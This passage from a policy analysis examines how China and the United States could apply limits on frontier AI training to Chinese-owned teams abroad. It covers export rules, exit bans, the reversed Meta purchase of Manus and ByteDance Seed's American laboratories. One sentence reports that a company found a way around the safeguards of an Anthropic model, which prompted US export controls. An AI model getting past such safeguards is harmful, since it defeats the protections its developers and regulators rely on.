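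It is unclear how hard a licence would be to get. The ministry has promised automatic licensing for "joint research and development using overseas resources", in the English wording of Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A parent and its subsidiary could argue that their work qualifies because the team uses foreign staff and chips. The ministry could reply that joint research means work with an independent foreign partner. If the ministry accepts the parent's argument, the rule will amount to a reporting duty. If not, the Singapore team could have to wait for a permit before seeing the parent's latest code.

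Where the code is written will matter too. Code that the team writes in Singapore is not exported from China, but few teams write everything locally. The Economist describes a Singapore-registered company, with both Chinese and Singaporean leaders, that uses contractors in Chengdu for most of its engineering. Its product reads text in images and probably falls outside the draft list. If a company with the same structure built frontier models, it would export technology from China each time its contractors delivered their work.

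### Older laws on transfers and crimes abroad

Article 2 of the Export Control Law of 2020 covers moving a controlled item out of China. It goes further than the catalogue by also covering a Chinese citizen or company that supplies the item to a foreign person or organization. This is a deemed export rule, which treats the release of technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing crosses a border. A Chinese researcher in Singapore could need a licence to explain a controlled method to a Singaporean colleague in the same office. Exporting without a licence can lead to a fine of five to ten times the value of the illegal business.

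This would create difficulties for half of the Singapore team, but only if the technology fell under the Export Control Law, which covers military, nuclear and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), along with other items that China controls for national security. Akin notes that Announcement 48 is based on separate trade laws outside the dual-use regime. Under those laws, two colleagues could discuss the same method in Singapore without exporting anything, provided that the method had not come from China. However, Beijing could move an AI technology into the export control system. When the ministries last revised the catalogue, in July 2025, they said that any dual-use technology in it would come under export control.

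Article 7 of the Criminal Law applies to Chinese citizens who commit a crime under Chinese law while abroad, although prosecutors may decline to pursue the case if the maximum sentence is three years or less. A Chinese researcher in Singapore who passed on state secrets or took part in smuggling prohibited technology could face prosecution in China. Training a large model is not a crime in China, and the article creates no new crimes, so training one in Singapore isn't a crime under Chinese law either.

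That could change quickly if China agreed to limits on AI. If the legislature made it a crime to train a model above the agreed limit, with a maximum sentence of five years, Article 7 would apply to every Chinese citizen on the Singapore team and at American laboratories. China would then have adopted the citizenship version of the promise, even if the new law didn't mention citizens abroad. To avoid this, it would have to exclude work abroad explicitly, or set a lower penalty and decline to prosecute.

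### Exit bans and limits on travel

Decree 841, in force since 15 September 2026, provides for exit bans for violations of technology export rules. These bans restrict individuals, whereas Order 837 works mainly through the company. An engineer in Hangzhou who sent restricted code to Singapore without a licence could be barred from leaving China. Because the new AI entries are still a draft, the violation would for now have to involve technology that is already controlled, or perhaps a failure to register.

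China could already stop researchers from leaving the country before the decree. Its 2012 exit and entry law lets a department of the State Council bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if it decides that the departure may endanger national security or interests. The decree ties an exit ban to a particular kind of offence, which should make the risk easier for companies to anticipate than under the older law, where a ban depends on an official judgment about what a person might do.

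Neither power can bring anyone back to China. A Chinese researcher who stays in Singapore can keep working there but has to give up visiting family at home. The threat is greatest for people who travel between the two sites, such as senior managers and engineers on secondment. An overseas team could keep its local staff but lose the people who connect it to the parent company.

Much of what is known about travel limits comes from press reports. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In 2026 the authorities temporarily barred the founders of Manus from leaving China. According to The Economist, several new arrivals in Singapore cited reports that China had extended travel restrictions to the relatives of AI researchers and executives. This evidence is second-hand, from people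 explaining why they won't go back, and no published rule appears to confirm it. If the reports are accurate, a researcher who moved to Singapore alone might have to choose between keeping the job and rejoining a spouse who could not leave China.

### What the Singapore team could still do

Suppose the ministries adopt the draft without changes and refuse every licence the parent requests. The Singapore team hires only people who already live abroad, writes its own code, rents foreign chips and trains a model to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. On their face, none of the rules above forbids this. The technology has not left China, so the team does not need an export licence, and there is no violation to punish under Decree 841. If the parent obtained approval for its investment, Order 837 does not restrict the size of the model either.

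Losing the parent's weights would still delay the team. In the earlier example, it needed about 145 days to finish a model begun in Hangzhou. Starting from nothing on the same chips would take about 319 days, because the team would need another 174 days to do the first 6 × 10^25 FLOP itself. The team could shorten this by starting from a published model. If openly released Chinese models remain close to the best private ones, a refusal to license weights will do little to slow the team down. Replacing the parent's unpublished training methods might be harder, because the team would have to rediscover them through experiments.

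The rules make sense as a way to keep Chinese technology from leaking to competitors. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a state media commentary, describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. It blames American investment rules for pushing companies to leave. A team that builds its own technology in Singapore causes no such loss and may bring knowledge back to Hangzhou. The Economist found that some Chinese founders now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea. These founders have hardly any technology for Beijing to license.

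The team may be less free in practice, for two reasons. First, the wording of the security review under Article 15 of Order 837 is broad enough that Beijing could probably refuse further funding for a laboratory it considered dangerous. Second, Chinese companies often follow official guidance that has no formal legal basis. The authorities have already discussed access to advanced models in private with the largest developers, and a parent company with nearly all its business in China would be unwise to ignore a request to close a project. Beijing could therefore probably stop the team if it wanted to, but the published rules do not require it to, which is what would matter to another government deciding whether to rely on a Chinese promise.

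### An order that would stop the training

Beijing could carry out the control version by ordering the parent company to ensure that no company it controls trains a model above the limit anywhere. Like the promise, the order would need a definition of control and a rule for adding up computation across all the group's sites.

The authorities could do much of this under Order 837, without a new law. Article 11 lets them classify overseas investments as encouraged, restricted or prohibited. They could prohibit investment in any business that trains above the limit, and the existing penalties would apply. The weakness is again that a parent can comply by selling the business. A useful order would therefore require the team to stop the training run before any sale, and would prevent the buyer from receiving partly trained weights. A parent that owned all the shares could carry this out by replacing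 the subsidiary's directors if they refused. If it owned only some of them, a local court might protect the other owners, as the French court did in the Fruehauf case.

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are another model for limits on AI. In October 2025 the commerce ministry issued Announcement 62, which restricts technology for mining and processing these metals. It also requires a licence for goods, technology and services that are not otherwise controlled, if the exporter knows they will materially assist such work abroad. It counts Chinese citizens and companies as exporters, along with everyone in China. A month later China suspended the measure until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States. It is unclear whether China has extended the suspension.

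A similar rule for AI would require a licence for any knowing help with a training run above the limit. The parent would need one to lend engineers or supply ordinary software to the Singapore team for such a run, even if none of it appeared in the catalogue. The rule would probably have to mention funding separately, because money is not a good, a technology or a service in the usual sense. It might also cover Chinese citizens at foreign laboratories, depending on whether the ministry regarded their work as an export of services.

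Singapore might object to either order as interference with a company under its own law. Beijing could not easily dismiss that complaint, since its justice ministry ruled in August 2026 that EU investigators had exceeded their jurisdiction in how they sought information from Chinese entities. Beijing could answer that it was instructing only a parent company in Hangzhou, but that argument is stronger for an order to stop funding a project than for a criminal law that applies to individual researchers abroad.

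## Manus, the company that moved to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, the startup that makes it, began in Beijing, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they complied. The case tested the government's power over an AI company that had left China, although the order reversed a change of owner and the research continued.

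### From Beijing to Meta

The founder, Xiao Hong, set up a company in Beijing in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus. A second company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in Singapore around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. Manus therefore had an entity in Singapore about two years before it moved its staff there.

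Manus launched in March 2025, and Chinese state media praised it as a symbol of national innovation. Two months later, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Washington, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI, began investigating Benchmark. A source told the news agency AFP that Manus had planned to send only a small team to Singapore to serve American customers, but decided to move everything because of the investigation (Anews, *Caught between great powers*, 2026). On this account, American rules did more than Chinese ones to push Manus out of China.

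Manus closed its Chinese offices in mid-2025 and blocked users in China. According to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *Meta收購Manus 中國大陸首度表態將評估審查*, about 40 of its 120 employees, mostly core engineers, moved to Singapore and the rest lost their jobs. Other accounts say most of the staff moved. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Reports conflict on whether Beijing agreed to the move. The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) says people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus did not ask for approval. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) says Beijing had approved the move. If Semafor is right, Beijing accepted the relocation but objected to the sale.

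Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. Fortune (2025) reported that most Manus employees would stay in Singapore.

### The investigation and the order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and investment abroad. In March regulators summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Both men went and then could not leave China.

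The legal status of that restriction is unclear. Five sources told Reuters that the authorities had barred the two men from leaving, but The Wall Street Journal described official guidance rather than a formal exit ban. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Decree 841, which now provides for exit bans over technology exports, took effect only in September.

On 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. The office is under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Chinese law does not allow an appeal. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in AI since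 the review rules took effect in 2021.

Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution, according to The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026). Meta then began to undo the purchase.

### What became of the staff, the code and the money

Work in Singapore continued while the founders were kept in China. Reuters reported on the day of the order that Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices and that their projects were going ahead. In early June, Meta barred them from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again, and it later resumed operations under its founding team, TechNode reported. Neither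 company appears to have said how many employees went back to Manus or whether any stayed with Meta.

Even less is known about the code. Meta owned Manus for about five months before it cut the connection, and there is no public account of what its engineers copied or later deleted. TechNode's *Manus says it will resume operating as an independent company* (2026) reports that Manus did schedule the deletion of everything affected users had created since the day of the sale, and let them make backups to restore afterwards. According to the Chambers analysis, it is doubtful that companies can cleanly reverse a merger of this kind. Former owners may be able to take back their shares, but it is harder to delete all the shared data or to separate teams and systems that have already been combined.

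Manus may have had only a modest amount of sensitive technology. It does not build its own AI model. Its software breaks a task into steps and passes them to existing Western models, so Meta had no frontier weights to return.

Returning the money was awkward because Meta had already paid the investors. In June several of them, including Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The final terms do not appear to be public. On 8 October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report whose headline gives the amount in Singapore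 dollars.

Manus has also promised to build products for the Chinese market, and in June it was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could later list its shares in Hong Kong. If the venture went ahead, the control version of a Chinese promise would cover Manus much more clearly than it would have under Meta.

Beijing's intervention changed who owned Manus but does not seem to have slowed its growth. The company's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne cites.

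### Which of Beijing's levers worked

The foreign-investment review is the only legal power the Chinese authorities are known to have used against the deal. It did not obviously apply, since an American company was buying a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The review rules require a filing when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, including key technologies. If reviewers treat the product first developed in Beijing as what Meta was really buying, the deal counts as an indirect investment in China.

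This is a reconstruction, because the office did not publish its reasoning. Commentary from people close to the Chinese government supports it. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarizes a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, in which the lawyer Shen Ziying says that Meta and Manus should have filed for review themselves. According to the post, reviewers may disregard a company's Singaporean registration if its technology, staff and data come from China. The post also quotes a researcher at a state institute who listed the growing concentration of algorithm development and model training in Singapore as one of the concerns. The order did not require Manus to move that work back.

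The Chinese origin of the technology helped to justify the review but did not lead to a separate penalty. Cui Fan, a trade law professor in Beijing, argued in January that the main issue under the export rules was what technology the founders' Chinese companies had sent abroad, when and how, rather than the sale from Singapore to the United States. According to a UDN article relaying a Financial Times report, officials examined whether the move to Singapore had needed an export licence. They have not announced an answer.

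A violation might have been hard to prove. The Chambers analysis points out that an existing entry in the export catalogue covered AI interfaces only if they were designed for Chinese or China's minority languages. The ministries did not propose the much broader AI entries in Announcement 48 until October. Under the export rules alone, Beijing might have been able to punish someone for an old transfer but not cancel the sale.

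The founders' presence in Beijing is the hardest of the three levers to assess. Undoing the deal required their cooperation, and they were in a poor position to refuse. Xiao still has Chinese nationality, according to The Straits Times' *The identity politics of Chinese firms in Singapore*, and Cui wrote that the core team still owned two companies in Beijing. But no published account describes what officials asked of the two men, or whether they gained their freedom by agreeing to the separation.

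Meta had its own reasons to comply. China blocks its apps, but Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising on them. Meta also had no visible support from the US government. Geopolitechs notes that neither the White House nor Congress commented on the order, perhaps because some American officials disliked the deal too. A buyer with no Chinese customers and strong US government backing might have ignored the order.

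The most likely explanation is that Beijing issued the order through its review, and the order was effective in Singapore because of the founders' position and Meta's business interests. Beijing could not have enforced it there through the review alone.

### What Singapore did

Singapore did very little in public. Its first official response was a written answer to a member of parliament on 3 February, when the Chinese investigation was already under way. The competition regulator was not reviewing Meta's purchase and had no reason to suspect a problem, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026). The ministry described acquisitions as a common way for startups and their investors to cash out, and did not mention China.

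Singapore's government first commented on the Chinese order on 6 July, ten weeks after it was issued. Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said that Beijing had not violated Singapore's laws and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin Global, *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026). He added that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

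Beijing would welcome that last remark, because it treats a company's departure as a matter for the country it is leaving. The remark applies less clearly to a company that has already moved, and Manus had been operating from Singapore for nearly a year when the order came. Chee did not claim that Singapore would have carried out the order. Singapore's government takes a similar position on American chip export controls, which it says it does not enforce.

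There is no public sign that Singapore either helped Beijing or got in its way. No one asked a Singaporean court to protect the sale, so it is still unclear whether a judge there would side with a local company against a foreign order, as the French court did for Fruehauf's subsidiary. Singapore's silence probably made the reversal easier. If China told a parent company in Hangzhou to close a laboratory in Singapore, Singapore's government might stay silent again. But if the parent refused, or the team found new owners, Beijing would need Singapore to act.

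Some analysts in Singapore want a more active approach. Kam (2026) warns in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge* that neutrality does not protect Singapore from the rivalry between the two powers. She proposes that Southeast Asian governments check who ultimately owns, finances and can direct an AI company, where its core technology came from, and whether its staff still have legal duties to another state. A government that had to decide which laboratories a Chinese promise covered would need much the same information.

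### Can Beijing reach a company that has left?

Many observers concluded that moving to Singapore no longer protects a Chinese startup. In The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said of companies that present themselves as Singaporean, "This road is over." Manus had moved its headquarters and core team, closed its Chinese offices and found an American owner, and Beijing still reversed the sale. Other companies took notice. Kam reports that MicoMind, another Chinese AI startup, distanced itself from American businesses after official warnings. Some prominent developers moved their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to mainland China, according to The Economist's December article in the Hindustan Times.

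A narrower reading is that Beijing can stop a sale when the founders return to China. Xiao and Ji were in Singapore when the authorities summoned them, and the outcome might have been different if they had stayed. Semafor's report supports part of this reading, suggesting that Manus's mistake was selling itself to an American company so soon after moving.

Founders are still leaving China. The Economist found that they now relocate more discreetly, some of them at the idea stage, and that more startups have both Chinese and foreign founders. Singapore also already has Chinese AI researchers. The magazine cites a study by Carnegie China, a think tank, which tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and found that Singapore was the fifth most common place for top Chinese researchers to do postgraduate study. Many stay there to work after their studies.

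Founders have a strong financial reason to leave China. The managers of one Singapore startup told The Economist that investors would value their company at ten to fifteen times as much in the United States as in China. But the article relies on interviews and examples and does not count departures, so it cannot show whether more founders left after the Manus order than before it.

The narrower reading is closer to the truth, but it puts too much weight on the founders' trip to Beijing. Manus had other ties to China, including companies in Beijing, investors who do most of their business there, and a buyer with Chinese customers. Beijing could have used any of these even if the founders had stayed in Singapore. A startup that begins abroad with foreign money and a foreign co-founder has few such ties. Later founders may therefore have learned from the Manus order which ties to avoid.

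### Why stopping research would be harder

Foreign-investment review applied to Manus because Meta, a foreign investor, gained control of the company. If a Chinese-owned team in Singapore trained a model above an agreed limit, there would be no foreign investment to review, so Beijing would have to use another power, such as an order to the parent company.

Beijing would also have to find out about the training. Meta announced its purchase of Manus on the day of the deal, and the regulators knew which companies had to reverse it. But a team can start a training run on rented chips without telling anyone outside the company, and the people running it may not be the famous founders whom Beijing can summon.

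The Manus case doesn't show how well Beijing could stop an overseas team's work, because Beijing never tried to stop Manus from working. It had good reason to want a successful company back under Chinese influence, and the new investors wanted the product to keep growing. An agreement on AI limits, however, would require Beijing to shut down work it might otherwise be proud of.

Delay also matters more for research than for a sale. Beijing's order came 119 days after Meta announced the purchase, and Meta did not cut Manus off from its systems until more than a month later. That delay was tolerable for a sale because the owners could still return the shares and the money. The second stage of training in the Singapore example takes about 145 days. If the team had started it on the day Meta announced the deal, it would have finished in late May, before the separation had properly begun. Reversing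 the sale would then have left the trained weights intact.

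## ByteDance's Seed teams in the United States

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has its headquarters in Beijing and, unlike Manus, has never tried to leave China. The Chinese authorities could therefore give its managers an order without summoning anyone from abroad. Its AI research division, Seed, has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. Whether the order also stopped research in California would depend partly on the US government, which would probably be the other party to any agreement to limit Chinese AI development.

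### What Seed does in America

ByteDance founded Seed in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Seed develops the models behind Doubao, which was China's most downloaded AI chatbot for most of 2025. It also makes image and video generators and does research in robotics and science.

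In February 2026 Seed was advertising nearly 100 jobs in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, where TikTok also has large offices. The work included producing "international data" for language models, improving tools that generate text, images and video, and building scientific models for drug discovery, according to *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Seed was also starting a research programme, Seed Edge, on models that can learn and use tools much as people do. ByteDance did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the jobs.

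Some of the work is central to building a frontier model. Within a few months of the Bloomberg report, or at an unstated date, ByteDance advertised for:

- a researcher in San Jose to work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for $208,800 to $616,000 a year plus equity (ByteDance's *Research Scientist, LLM Pretraining (Seed-LLM)* (2026))
- an engineer in Seattle to make training faster and more reliable on large clusters of chips (ByteDance's *Research Engineer*)
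- a researcher in San Jose to predict the limits of a model's performance and design tests based on its internal mechanisms (ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025)).

A limit on training would directly affect the first two jobs, but the researcher in the third could do much of the work on existing models.

### How much the American staff contribute

There is little public evidence of how many people work for Seed in the United States. Job advertisements show whom ByteDance wanted to hire, but not how many people it hired. Tech Buzz China (2026), which profiles Chinese AI researchers, puts Seed's staff at about 1,500 but doesn't break that figure down by country. A hundred new hires would be about 7 per cent of that total, not counting people already working in the American offices.

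The career of Wu Yonghui, Seed's head of basic research, is the strongest hint that these offices matter. He spent 17 years at Google, where he helped lead work on its Gemini models, and joined ByteDance in early 2025. He reports directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. Wu took charge of infrastructure and algorithm design for large models, and several of Seed's technical leaders began reporting to him, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025).

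LabIndex's online directory entry *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)* lists Wu's location as San Jose. The entry gives no source, and neither ByteDance nor a news organization appears to have confirmed the location. If the listing is correct, Wu, who directs basic research for the whole division, works outside China, and the American offices are more important than their headcount suggests.

Seed's research papers do not settle the question. ByteDance Seed lists the technical report on its image generator Seedream 3.0 under "Seed Vision Team", which could include people in any of the three countries. ByteDance Seed's *Infrastructures* page features a 2025 paper on how a few slow machines can delay a training run that uses thousands of chips. The Seattle job was in the same infrastructure team, but that does not mean anyone in Seattle worked on the paper.

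ByteDance does not appear to have published how much computing power its American staff use. Even that figure would not show where the chips are, because a researcher in San Jose can start a training run in another country. If the chips were in China, a promise limited to Chinese territory would cover the run, even though the person in charge was in California. To work out which office was responsible for a model, inspectors would need ByteDance's internal records of who started each run and where it took place.

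### TikTok and the definition of control

ByteDance sold parts of its US TikTok business to non-Chinese owners a few weeks before the Bloomberg report. The sale does not seem to have included Seed, since Bloomberg mentioned the sale only as background and ByteDance was still recruiting for Seed in San Jose in October. Lawmakers had wanted the sale because they feared that ByteDance could collect Americans' data or use TikTok's recommendations to spread messages favourable to Beijing. ByteDance denied doing either. These concerns were about an app with millions of American users and do not apply in the same way to a research laboratory.

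However, an AI agreement could borrow the definition of control in the 2024 law that forced the sale. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China, if it has its headquarters in that country, if owners from there hold at least 20 per cent of it, or if they can direct it.

This would matter for ByteDance because its top holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If only the place of incorporation counted, as was largely the case in *Barcelona Traction*, neither the holding company nor its American subsidiary would be Chinese. Under the 2024 definition, both would count as controlled by China. Washington could propose the same wording for the control version of the promise, but Beijing condemned the TikTok law and might be reluctant to copy from it.

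### What an order from Beijing could stop

The Chinese authorities could tell ByteDance to cut the American laboratories' budget, end their access to the company's code and stop hiring. Managers in Beijing could probably do all of this within days.

The legal basis for applying Chinese limits to these teams is less certain. Order 837, the regulation on overseas investment, might not apply to money that came from the Cayman holding company instead of a mainland investor. Announcement 48, the draft list of controlled AI technologies, would require a licence to send the most capable models' code and weights to California, but not to write new code there. In practice, ByteDance has so much business in China that it would probably follow even an informal request from the Chinese government.

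Beijing could not stop the researchers from changing employers, and they already move between Chinese and American companies. Qiao Siyuan, a core member of Seed who had worked at Google DeepMind, left for Meta in 2025, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost. At least seven people left Seed that year, though not all because a competitor had recruited them. California law makes it very hard for an employer to stop former staff from joining a competitor. ByteDance could sue former employees for taking its code, but not for using their skills.

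An American competitor could easily afford these researchers. The middle of the salary range in the pretraining advertisement is about $412,000, so hiring 100 people at that rate would cost

100 × $412,000 ≈ $41 million a year,

not counting equity. Researchers on work visas would be in a particular hurry, because they generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country.

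Beijing might therefore hold back more research by ordering ByteDance to reassign the staff than by ordering it to dismiss them. If ByteDance moved its pretraining researchers to drug discovery and kept paying them well, fewer would have a reason to leave. But this would be expensive, and some would leave anyway to continue working on pretraining.

### Keeping the safety research

A badly worded limit could also stop work that both governments would want to continue, such as safety research. In October 2026 Seed announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for it in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, and preparedness means planning for dangerous abilities or behaviour before they appear. The team will work on safety training, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools for monitoring and explaining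 a model's behaviour, and test environments for AI agents, according to the Reuters report *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters called this a rare public commitment to safety research by a major Chinese developer.

An agreement that closed Seed's overseas offices or capped their headcount would also stop the safety work in San Jose. A cap on the team's total computing power could have the same effect, since Seed has promised the safety researchers about as much computing power as its frontier-model teams receive. A limit on the size of each training run would do less harm, because the safety researchers could still test and modify models below the limit.

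An exemption for safety research would help, but it would be hard to police. ByteDance Seed describes the new team's purpose as "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem". Better training methods can make a model both more reliable and more capable, and the evaluation job in San Jose could serve either purpose. If the exemption depended on a team's name, a company would have a reason to move frontier work into that team, so inspectors would have to look at the experiments themselves.

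Limits that name a particular division would also go out of date. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety alongside Seed. It collects, generates and checks data for ByteDance's foundation models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* puts its size at around 1,000 people. A limit that covered only Seed would miss this department, even though its work affects how good the models are.

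### American rules on sharing technology

The United States already restricts what researchers on its territory may share with foreigners. Like China's Export Control Law, the American regulations have a deemed export rule, so showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in San Jose counts as an export to the colleague's home country. The rule does not apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents.

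A deemed export needs a licence only if the technology is controlled for the country in question, and much of what AI researchers discuss is not. Published research is generally exempt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

In a letter to the American AI company Anthropic dated 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Officials acted after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such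 short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The department kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its security commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

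The letter applied only to Anthropic, not ByteDance, and it no longer restricts Anthropic. The department could send ByteDance a similar letter about a model developed in San Jose, but it would have to defend the unusual legal claims that an AI model is itself controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code, and that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. The department took the opposite view of remote access to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give it clear authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that authority in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive struck down.

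One of the letter's legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence agencies, including those of China. The department might find it easier to argue that this risk applies to a company headquartered in Beijing than to Anthropic.

### Why an export rule would not stop the research

Suppose the agreed limit is 10^26 FLOP and Seed's staff in San Jose use chips in the United States to train a model with twice that amount. The Commerce Department sends ByteDance a letter with the same terms as the one to Anthropic.

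| What happens in San Jose | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| US citizens continue training the model | No |
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa uses the model in the office | Yes |
| The team sends the weights to Beijing | Yes |
| An engineer in Beijing uses the model through an API | Yes under the June letter, but no under the department's earlier approach |

The letter would prevent Beijing from getting the model, but the laboratory could still finish training it. China would then have broken the control version of its promise, even though ByteDance had complied with American law.

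The rule could still disrupt the work for a while. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and a laboratory where foreigners did most of the training might have to stop until it replaced them or got licences. ByteDance does not appear to have published the nationalities of its US staff. The listing for the evaluation job ruled out sponsoring an H-1B visa, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, but that is only one job.

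The two countries' rules would differ for some people. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under US export law, so a researcher with that status could keep using the model under the letter. The version of the promise based on citizenship would require the researcher to stop.

Sending work between the two countries could also become difficult. Under China's draft list, ByteDance might need a Chinese licence to send a model to San Jose for further training. It might then need an American licence to send the model back if the Commerce Department controlled it, because American export rules apply to technology located in the United States even if it came from elsewhere. These obstacles might persuade ByteDance to keep its teams separate, but they would not limit how large a model either team could train.

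### Could Washington stop the training?

American export law can restrict what people do as well as what they export. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at certain factories in China. Under that rule, US persons include anyone in the United States, so a similar rule for AI could reach everyone in Seed's American offices, including Chinese citizens.

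But Congress has allowed such rules only for certain purposes, mainly weapons of mass destruction and support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. Commercial AI research would not obviously qualify. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 lawmakers from both parties urged the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies. Such a ban would affect Seed only if officials could show that its work supported one of those agencies.

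The president could also use emergency economic powers under a 1977 law to block dealings with ByteDance. That could cut off the laboratories' bank accounts and chip contracts, and ByteDance would probably challenge it in court. The sanction would apply to ByteDance, so the researchers could continue similar work at another company.

The simplest approach would be an American law against training any model above the limit. It would cover ByteDance's laboratories just as it would Google's. Congress would be much more likely to pass it if the United States had accepted the same limit as China.

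### What Congress has looked at

No 2026 bill or congressional inquiry appears to focus on Chinese AI laboratories in the United States. The closest is the ADVERSARIES Act, which two senators introduced in August. It would require the Commerce Department to review whether American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can buy controlled products that their parent companies cannot, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The review would cover Seed's laboratories only if ByteDance were on one of two US blacklists, and it would examine their purchases, not their research.

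Another proposal, a House bill, would direct officials to identify Chinese entities that improperly copy American models through distillation and to consider sanctions against them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The article mentions ByteDance as a large competitor, not as a company accused of copying.

A Republican bill from July would treat every business based in China as an instrument of the Chinese state in economic espionage cases, according to IANS's *US bill targets Chinese firms in espionage cases* (2026). This could make engineers at American laboratories more cautious about joining Seed, because a trade secrets dispute could more easily become an espionage case. The bill would not stop Seed from hiring people who brought no secrets with them.

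Congress has also investigated American companies that use Chinese models. In April two House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Their findings appeared in November in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation was about American businesses' use of models developed in China, so Seed's offices in San Jose and Seattle were largely outside its scope.

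### What Washington would want

The United States could act against Seed's laboratories to enforce a promise China had made to it, to keep the laboratories from helping China, or to bring their researchers into American companies. These aims would lead to different policies, and only the first would require the training to stop.

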